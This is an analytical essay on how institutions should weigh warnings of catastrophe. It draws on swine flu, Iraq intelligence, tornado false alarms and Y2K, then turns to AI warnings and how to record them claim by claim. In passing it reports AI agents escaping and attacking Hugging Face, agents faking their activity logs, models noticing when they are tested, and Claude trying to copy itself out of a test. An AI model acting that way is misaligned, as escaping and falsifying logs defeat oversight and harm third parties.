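In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu, and one died after a forced march. They had a new strain that resembled the virus of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. New strains also tended to cause a few cases late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. An outbreak the following winter would also have fitted two looser theories, that epidemics came every 11 years and that virulent strains returned after 60 or 70 years.

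David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed that the federal government buy 200 million doses and the states use them to vaccinate everybody before the next season. He had good reason to hurry, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. The $135 million he asked for also looked small beside the $7 billion the 1957 pandemic had cost the country.

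At a meeting of the CDC's advisory committee in March, Russell Alexander suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because people might die before the doses reached them. The committee never really discussed his proposal. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously for the programme, and he announced it afterwards. He later said he thought "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

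Some of the new evidence suggested a milder disease. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and nobody became seriously ill. Monkeys in an American study also became only mildly ill. Officials reconsidered the programme in June and July but carried on. Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries from the vaccine.

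Vaccination began in the autumn. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of these patients had died. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The CDC suspended the programme after 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

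The federal health department had spent over $100 million, and state and local agencies had spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that settlements and legal costs probably came to another $100 million. The programme did leave the country with a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of vaccines.

Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to draw lessons from the affair. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a steady loss of credibility for public health authorities. Its main lesson is that making the vaccine and giving it to people were separate decisions. Manufacturers needed a quick answer because they had to buy the eggs in which they would grow the virus, but the decision to vaccinate the whole country could have waited past March.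 Sencer put both decisions into one memorandum, which gave everyone above him two weeks to consider a plan for 200 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine at once and started mass vaccination only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

Waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating works only if people can be vaccinated faster than the virus spreads. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, but nobody tested this, and the experience of 1957 suggests they were optimistic. On the other hand, the states that doubted the danger were still unprepared six months after Ford's announcement, so Sencer's plan gained less time than he had hoped.

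Sencer and his superior in the health department were also proud of refusing to estimate the chance of a pandemic. Almost every expert had told Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not, but Ford heard only that it was possible and that the probability was unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg think this left him stuck in July, because he had no estimate to revise when the evidence changed. They recommend asking experts who won't give probabilities what evidence would make them change course, and to what, as Alexander had in effect once asked Sencer.

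Reuel Stallones, one of the experts involved, summed up the committee's reasoning as a table of four cells. In his account, avoidable harm could occur only if there was a pandemic and no vaccination programme. The committee had therefore treated a programme without a pandemic as harmless, but the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome occurred in that situation.

Looking back, Hansen and Tickner aren't convinced the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time. Grabo's point about a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor applies here too. A modest chance of another 1918 flu pandemic easily justified spending $135 million, but it was a much stronger reason to make the vaccine than to give it to the entire population.

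### Iraq's weapons, 2002

The most damaging false alarm of recent decades came from US intelligence agencies. In October 2002 they concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

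The Iraq War killed nearly 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and it cost the US government about $800 billion. It is hard to say how much of this the intelligence estimate caused. The Bush administration was already arguing for war when senators asked for the document, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks. But the estimate gave legislators another reason to vote for war.

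An earlier missed warning helped cause the error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had believed, and the analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. When later inspections found little, many took this as a sign that Iraq had become better at hiding things. If finding weapons and finding none both support the same belief, the search has a likelihood ratio of about one and can't correct the mistake.

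The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one defector, known as Curveball. German intelligence was questioning him, and American analysts could not interview him. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Other agencies believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, but experts at the Energy Department doubted it. The classified estimate included these objections, but the public version left out most of them.

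The two false alarms did very different amounts of harm, largely because officials could stop vaccinating in December 1976 but could not undo the invasion of Iraq. The false alarm about Iraq also made later American warnings less credible, and was one reason European officials doubted those about Ukraine 19 years later.

### Whether people stop listening

Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect most closely with tornado warnings, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed each one. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed.

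Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Death counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, so they had to infer that people in areas with higher ratios had paid less attention.

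For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households in the affected counties within weeks of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. They completed 804 interviews about what people had done in response. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of acting by about 18%. The response rate was only 11%, and they urge caution. With only 17 counties in the sample, some other difference between the counties could have produced the result.

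Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The false-alarm ratio of a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were more common were a little more likely to report taking action, perhaps because people who follow the warnings closely notice more of the false ones and also take more precautions. The surveys relied on a commercial panel and people's memories of past storms, so this evidence is no stronger than that of Trainor and colleagues.

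Both surveys found that people have little idea what share of warnings are false. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, respondents guessed on average that 39% were false, when the average in their own counties was nearly 90%, and their guesses were unrelated to the local figures. If false alarms do change behaviour, it is probably not because people keep track of how many warnings were false.

Public trust in a forecaster may matter more than an accurate count of its false alarms. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) used a September 2012 survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Ripberger and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Tornadoes that came without a warning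 also counted as errors, so a forecaster can't protect its credibility just by warning less often.

Studies of flood warnings in Japan also disagree. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region and found that people who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* surveyed 419 residents of Chiba after a storm in 2023 and found no significant effect.

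People can also tire of warnings that are sound. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used mobile phone location data to study responses to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less as the war went on. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that 8% to 15% of the casualties later in the war could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start. Learning which alerts were reliable did not explain the decline, and people responded least when they had lived under a state of emergency for a long time.

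The Weather Service has reduced its false alarms, but it also misses more tornadoes and gives less notice of others. According to *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a 2017 report in The Christian Science Monitor, forecasters had become no more skilful but were waiting for stronger evidence before they warned. Simmons and Sutter had found that the lives saved by fewer false alarms roughly equal those lost through shorter notice.

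An agency can protect its credibility by explaining its false alarms and by stating probabilities in its warnings. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, though repeated false alarms do more damage. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that gave a probability.

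These findings apply only loosely to AI. A family deciding whether to shelter from a tornado loses little if the warning is wrong and finds out within the hour, whereas a minister weighing an AI warning may have much more at stake and wait years to learn whether it was right. AI warnings are also far less frequent, so officials may remember each failure for longer. Still, the research doesn't support the common belief that a single missed date will destroy everyone's trust, especially if the people who gave the warning stated the odds and explain what went wrong.

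### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning can also lose credibility because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that banks, power grids and government offices could fail on 1 January 2000, and common estimates put the worldwide cost of repairs between $300 billion and $600 billion. When little went wrong that day, many people decided the warnings had been a hoax. The European Environment Agency's first collection listed the problem as a possible false alarm for later study.

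The Y2K bug was real, and some errors occurred despite efforts to prevent them. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. On New Year's Eve 1999, the ground system that processed pictures from some US spy satellites failed for several hours.

It is less clear whether the danger from the Y2K bug justified the spending. Countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin cites such comparisons to argue that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that started late depended less on computers and could use fixes that others had already paid for. Both sides may be right, since the worst failures needed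 preventing but much of the money probably went on systems that could safely have failed for a day.

A quiet New Year's Day could not settle whether the danger had been real. If good repairs would prevent disaster nine times in ten, a quiet day was 90% likely with a real danger and nearly certain without one. Someone who had put the chance of a real danger at 50% should therefore have lowered it only to about 47%. If nobody had repaired anything, and a real danger would then have caused disaster nine times in ten, the same quiet day should have lowered the estimate to about 9%.

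Engineers had better evidence before the date than after it, because they could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and see whether it failed. AI companies can similarly keep the results of tests they ran before fixing a dangerous behaviour. Without those results, nobody can later tell whether the company removed a danger or the danger never existed. Israeli commanders had the same difficulty in September 2023, when they could not tell whether their reinforcements had stopped an attack.

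### Whether alarm about AI has backfired

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for large language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that AI alarms have already done harm. He criticizes people who tried to slow AI down by warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was close. In his view, they instead gave AI companies free publicity, which helped make the companies rich and persuaded the White House that the nation's survival depended on their models.

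Marcus thinks this hype may partly explain a clash between the US government and Anthropic. Dario Amodei resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. By Marcus's account, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth angrily rejected his objections and got Sam Altman of OpenAI to sign a contract full of loopholes. Marcus also complains that talk of doom distracts from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and fears that people will not believe the warnings when AGI does arrive. He still wants much more work on AI safety to prepare for AGI, and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long.

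His case that the alarm was overstated looks weaker than when he made it. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that forecasts of AGI within two to three years did not "pass the sniff test", pointing out that language models made elementary mistakes and could not do a scientist's work. Those years run to 2028. Meanwhile progress has outrun most forecasts, as Todd found, and Lifland and colleagues have brought their dates forward to 2027. People can only use up their credibility by crying wolf if the wolf fails to come. (Critics sometimes blame safety advocates for failed predictions that they may never have made, which is a separate dispute.)

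The argument about publicity is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the warnings were correct. Anyone who tells a government that a technology may become dangerously powerful also gives it a reason to want the technology first. Trump's task force, whose first aim is to keep America in the lead, fits this argument well. But Marcus does not show that the warnings made much difference. The companies were already advertising how powerful their models were, and investors and generals could try the products. Without the warnings, the same race might well have happened with less attention to safety.

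If Marcus is right about the publicity, that is a reason to watch how officials respond to warnings, but not a reason to think the danger less likely. A government that responds to a warning about losing control of AI by building more powerful AI sooner has probably made the danger worse.

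## Recording a warning as separate claims

AI safety advocates and the people who accuse them of crying wolf often disagree about what the advocates predicted. An institution can avoid much of that argument by writing down each warning before anyone judges it. A warning usually contains several claims, so the record needs a separate field for each one.

| Field | What to write down | How it can be wrong on its own |
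|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the harm would come about | The harm comes by another route |
| Capability | What AI would have to be able to do | AI never gets that far, or the harm takes less |
| Date | When, or within what period | The event comes later or sooner |
| Probability | The odds, and what they are conditional on | The danger is real but much less likely, or more |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | The event happens but does less damage, or more |
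| Evidence | What the speaker offers in support | The evidence is poor, but better evidence exists elsewhere |
| Remedy | What the speaker wants done | It would not work, or would do more harm than good |
| Test | What would show the claim wrong | A real danger could pass the test unnoticed |

Whoever fills in the record should copy the exact words of the warning, note the speaker's name and the date, and leave a field blank if the speaker gave no information for it. Officials can then ask about the blanks.

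### Why one part can fail without the others

Some of the alarms in earlier sections were wrong in only one field of the record. The warnings in the winter of 1939–40 had the wrong date. The corn blight returned in 1971 as expected but was much less severe. In 1973 Eli Zeira used the wrong test, watching for a bombing campaign that Egypt no longer planned.

A forecast date is of little use unless the record also names the capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. An official who recorded either date as "human-level AI" could mislead a reader by 69 years.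 Clear definitions won't remove all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Separate fields also keep a low probability for the whole warning from hiding a high probability for one of its claims. Suppose a researcher warns that within a year AI agents will take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A ministry official might think it 30% likely that agents become able to do this in time, 20% likely that they then do it, and 50% likely that the damage is then so large. The whole scenario is then 3% likely, but the 30% chance that agents become able to do it is reason enough to start securing the ministry's own networks. The 3% also leaves out the chance that agents do the same damage more slowly, or by a route that nobody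 described.

People most often reject a whole warning because they dislike the remedy. If an engineer reports seepage at a dam and demands its demolition, the authority may refuse the demolition but still has to deal with the seepage. California had a similar argument over SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required the leading AI companies to check whether their products could cause mass deaths, accept yearly outside audits and maintain a way to shut their models down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he later vetoed it.

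It was fair to call the evidence "hypothetical" in 2024, but that gave no reason to doubt the mechanism. After OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna thinks regulation should come from Washington, which is consistent with accepting that AI agents may escape and attack other companies.

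### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published only a much smaller version. Its announcement listed ways people might misuse the full model, such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online and automating abuse, spam and phishing.

OpenAI gave no probability or date for the harms it listed, which fell far short of catastrophe. Its remedy was to withhold the full model and discuss the policy again in six months. The company called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

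OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had published their own copy.

The mechanism has held up well, because people have since used stronger models for everything on OpenAI's list. The capability claim was probably premature, since GPT-2 couldn't stay coherent for long. The remedy gained a few months at most. Asking only whether OpenAI was "right about GPT-2" means combining these three answers into one, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do about the next model.

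### The pause letter, 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also asked the laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause.

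The signatories posed the dangers as questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They also asked about machines flooding the world with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace people. These dangers involve different mechanisms. Propaganda needs only a fluent language model, whereas replacing humanity needs a system far more capable than GPT-4. The record should list each danger separately, because the weakest of the four claims may otherwise discredit the rest.

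The letter contains no probability and no date for a disaster. The signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but did not claim that GPT-4 itself would cause a catastrophe. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once confident that the risks would be manageable. They offered no way to tell when that confidence would be justified, so the test field stays nearly empty.

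No leading laboratory paused, and the six months passed without a catastrophe. That is almost no evidence about any of the four dangers. Critics also objected that nobody could verify a pause, or that it would help China catch up. These objections are serious, but they apply only to the remedy, so they belong in the remedy field.

### Hubinger's estimate, 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a public thread on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about how seriously people at the company took the danger. The Fox Business article *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's posts at length, and an official could use them to fill in the record.

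| Field | Hubinger's warning |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, and nobody knows how to make it share human aims |
| Capability | Superintelligence; the risk from present models is low |
| Date | Within the next decade, so by September 2036 |
| Probability | More than 10%, as a personal estimate |
| Severity | The death of all humans |
| Evidence | Self-improvement is going faster than Anthropic expected, and the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
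| Remedy | None |
| Test | None |

The note about present models is important and easy to leave out. An official who records only "10% chance of extinction" might order an emergency review of products already on sale, which Hubinger considers low-risk, and neglect the companies' internal research, which is what worries him.

"More than 10%" sets a minimum but no maximum. Hubinger doesn't make clear whether the figure assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are or already allows for their response, so an official should ask. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reasonably cautions that the figure is one person's estimate, not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement.

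People outside the field may also interpret such a figure differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone else would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. An official should therefore ask how the speaker arrived at the number. But a speaker who sincerely estimates 10% means 10%, even if the estimate is a guess, and Hubinger gave no sign of meaning less.

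### Merging several people's claims

Three people made similar statements that week. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, and gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability and a longer period. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", that this could happen in the next few years, and that more senior staff tended to be more worried. Marks gave no probability.

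A careless summary could combine their statements as "Anthropic researchers put the chance of extinction by 2030 at over 10%", but none of them wrote that. Hubinger began with "Jacob is correct here", which makes this mistake easy, but he left out Coxon's date when he restated the claim and then gave his own.

Small changes of this sort appeared in print within days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes Coxon correctly in the text, but the headline presents his report of other people's beliefs as his own claim. Forlini also accuses him of not answering what anyone is supposed to do. Coxon had tentatively mentioned a remedy in his thread, writing that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

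Forlini's criticism of the evidence is stronger. Coxon cited no documents and no particular decision that a regulator could examine. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He also said that models detect when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of the work. An outsider could check that claim. The record should therefore list "neither company is acting responsibly" as an opinion with little support, and the models' awareness of tests as a separate observation. The next step is to decide how much Coxon's experience and motives should count.

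Severity causes the same problem when journalists list several people's estimates of "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% refers to extinction, while Dario Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly". The two estimates look similar, but Amodei's could include many futures in which most people survive.

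### How a possibility becomes a prediction

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose told a panel of AI experts that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". This counts against the advocates only if someone predicted that those systems would end the world.

A writer who supports AI safety then looked for specific predictions of catastrophe that had since failed. None of the accusations the writer collected cited one, and an appeal on Twitter didn't turn one up. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal and most of the writer's followers also supported AI safety. Still, the accusers had good reason to cite a failed prediction if they knew of one.

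Critics mostly cited calls for regulation rather than forecasts. The pause letter was a popular example, although it contains no forecast. Others cited GPT-2, which some 2019 headlines had called "too dangerous" to release. In later retellings, the danger went from spam to something like catastrophe. In each case, somebody had written that a system might be dangerous and proposed a precaution, and critics later treated the precaution as a prediction that disaster would follow without it. But people often take precautions against events they don't expect, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

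Critics also treated forecasts as failed before the dates people had actually given. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so as late as 2043. Within two years, some critics were accusing him of crying wolf.

A few of the replies found real mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, classed every model trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 computing operations as able to threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to halt work on any such model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, and that model did no such harm. The threshold was far too low, although this was not a failed forecast. A record would show the error under both the capability claim and the remedy claim.

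The search dates from early 2025. The defence that advocates made no dated predictions has weakened since then, because *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and Amodei's essay of September 2026 both give dates for particular developments.

Sceptical retellings can also replace the warning's mechanism with a different one. Hubinger named superintelligence arising from self-improvement as his worry. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that Hubinger must really mean agents like those in the summer's attacks, with hacking tools, few restrictions and nobody watching them. His solution is to stop developing that kind of agent. Newport doubts that such agents can ever become superintelligent, which is a legitimate objection to the capability claim. He also writes that Anthropic's staff have declared no interest in stopping, but Marks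 wrote in the post Newport quotes that many staff desperately want to slow down.

Campaigners also distort claims. In late 2024, researchers reported that Anthropic's Claude had tried to copy itself out of a test. A popular Twitter account spread the result without mentioning that the researchers had set up the situation deliberately, so a laboratory finding looked like an escape.

### Formal channels

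A few laws now give warnings about AI an official route. Under Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and contain at least:

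- a contact point at the company that provides the model;
- a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant.

The Commission may then use its powers to request documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. These requirements cover the mechanism and the evidence reasonably well, but they don't require the panel to state a probability, a date or a test. Hubinger's warning would probably not qualify, because it concerns a system that doesn't exist yet and he considers existing systems low-risk.

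California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers. A report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

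The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, or by someone tampering with or stealing one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

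In August 2026 a state official told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that investigators found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law's clause on deception arguably applies, since the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, but the state would also have had to find a material increase in catastrophic risk. Legislators also learned that they could check very little, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

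California may widen the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the triage of incident reports among the design choices the state still has to make, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Eight days after that report, the Governor of California announced recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

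Senate Bill 53 also protects some employees who raise an alarm before anything has happened. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so he probably would not have qualified, and a post on X is not a protected route in any case.

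Coxon's public post had over 150 million views within two days. An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, logged the warning. But its summary, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), merges Coxon's claims with Hubinger's and leaves out the probability and the dates. An institution that records only what arrives through its own channels would have missed the resignation, so someone on staff has to write up public warnings too.

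Less than four weeks later, Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council alongside representatives of large AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited him while members were considering a package of AI bills. At a hearing, officials can ask a witness what he saw, how likely he thinks the harm is, and what would change his mind.

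## Weighing the person who gives the warning

After recording a claim, officials must decide how far to believe it, which depends partly on who made it. They tend to judge that person by rank, fame or manner. Senior Israeli officers dismissed the young women who watched Hamas train every day, while a huge audience read Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Neither the women's low rank nor the size of Coxon's audience had any bearing on whether they were right.

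### The Cassandra coefficient

The best-known attempt at something better is the "Cassandra coefficient", a checklist of 24 factors under four headings. It is named after the princess in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed. It comes from *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, and R.P. Eddy, who also served on the National Security Council. Users score each factor high, medium, low or absent, according to a security blog run by IBM. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* lists all 24 factors by name, and the table puts them in plainer words.

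| Heading | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warner | Proven expertise; reliance on data; an unusual angle of thought; a habit of questioning; a sense of personal responsibility; high anxiety; an off-putting personality |
| The decision-maker | Nobody clearly in charge; a fixed agenda; too little expertise to follow the argument; ideological dislike of the remedy; cowardice; half-measures; failure to notice the unusual |
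| The issue | It has never happened before; it is too big to take in; it sounds outlandish; experts wrongly agree that all is well; it is so obvious that people overlook it; a response is available |
| The critics | They demand proof that would come too late; they have a personal or professional stake; they reject the warning without being experts; they say that now is not the time |

Clarke considers the warner the most important of the four. In a video for Big Think, he describes true Cassandras as internationally recognised experts who have typically never predicted a disaster before. They usually run the programme that collects the data, see a pattern before their colleagues, and become more strident when people ignore them. He also asks whether the critics dispute the data or reject the warning out of hand, and whether anyone is paying them, as tobacco companies once paid experts to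 say smoking was harmless.

In a 2017 article for the news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone unless its makers give it the right aims from the start. Clarke and Eddy compared him to the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded, but they left the question open and did not go through their own criteria.

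Yudkowsky gets a mixed result on Clarke's tests. He plainly felt responsible, and Clarke and Eddy called him divisive. The issue had no precedent, and no international body was in charge of it. The result is much less clear on expertise and data, which Clarke stresses most. Yudkowsky was well known in the field, but his case was theoretical because nobody could collect data on a superintelligence that did not exist. He also fails Clarke's test of never having predicted a disaster before. In about 1999 he wrote that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by about 2010 and would, by default, cause human extinction. That date passed without the disaster. He was less exact about AI. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody could know which. That range runs from 2022 to 2077, so no missed date can count against the AI warning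 yet.

Yudkowsky's later critics also consider whether the warner changes his mind, which the checklist omits. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, accuses both men of persistently failing to update their beliefs. Lawfare observed in December 2025 that AI had changed a great deal since 2022 but Yudkowsky's pessimism had not. He did make one very large change, however, when he decided that building superintelligence was dangerous, soon after founding an institute to build it in 2000. Holding a view for twenty years is a fault only if the evidence should have changed it, and an official who suspects this should ask him which evidence should have done so.

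### What is wrong with the checklist

Clarke explains in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that the idea came from noticing how often an investigation after a disaster finds an expert who foresaw it. So he and Eddy began with actual disasters and warners who had been right. Their cases may show what such people have in common, but an official also needs to know how many mistaken warners share the same traits. Suppose 90% of the people who were right relied on data. If only 30% of the people who were wrong did so, the likelihood ratio is 3, and relying on data is evidence that a warner is right. If 90% of them did too, the ratio is 1, and the trait doesn't help the official distinguish between the two groups.

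The book can't show which is nearer the truth, because it gives little space to failed warnings such as the "population bomb" prediction of growing famines from the 1970s. A reader commenting on Clarke's essay pointed out that anyone could forecast economic disaster for every major city on Earth and be right about a few of them. An investigator who started from those few cities would find an accurate warning for each one.

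Bayesian Investor, a reviewer of Clarke and Eddy's book who picks stocks for a living, sees thousands of competent people warning that some company is in trouble. The analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, one of the book's Cassandras, looks to the reviewer little different from the many who were mistaken. The reviewer also scored the book's case of the warnings about Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. The warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the issue and the critics low, which would have given the warnings fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might well have scored the case differently. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, points out that they rely on an analyst's subjective judgment and reject any formula, so two careful users of their method can easily disagree.

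The checklist also fails to separate whether a warning is true from whether people will ignore it. Nearly all the factors under "the decision-maker" concern whether people will ignore it. A minister with a fixed agenda will dismiss sound and unsound warnings alike, so the minister's agenda is no reason to believe either. Those factors can help an institution find its own blind spots, but they should not make it more confident that the danger is real.

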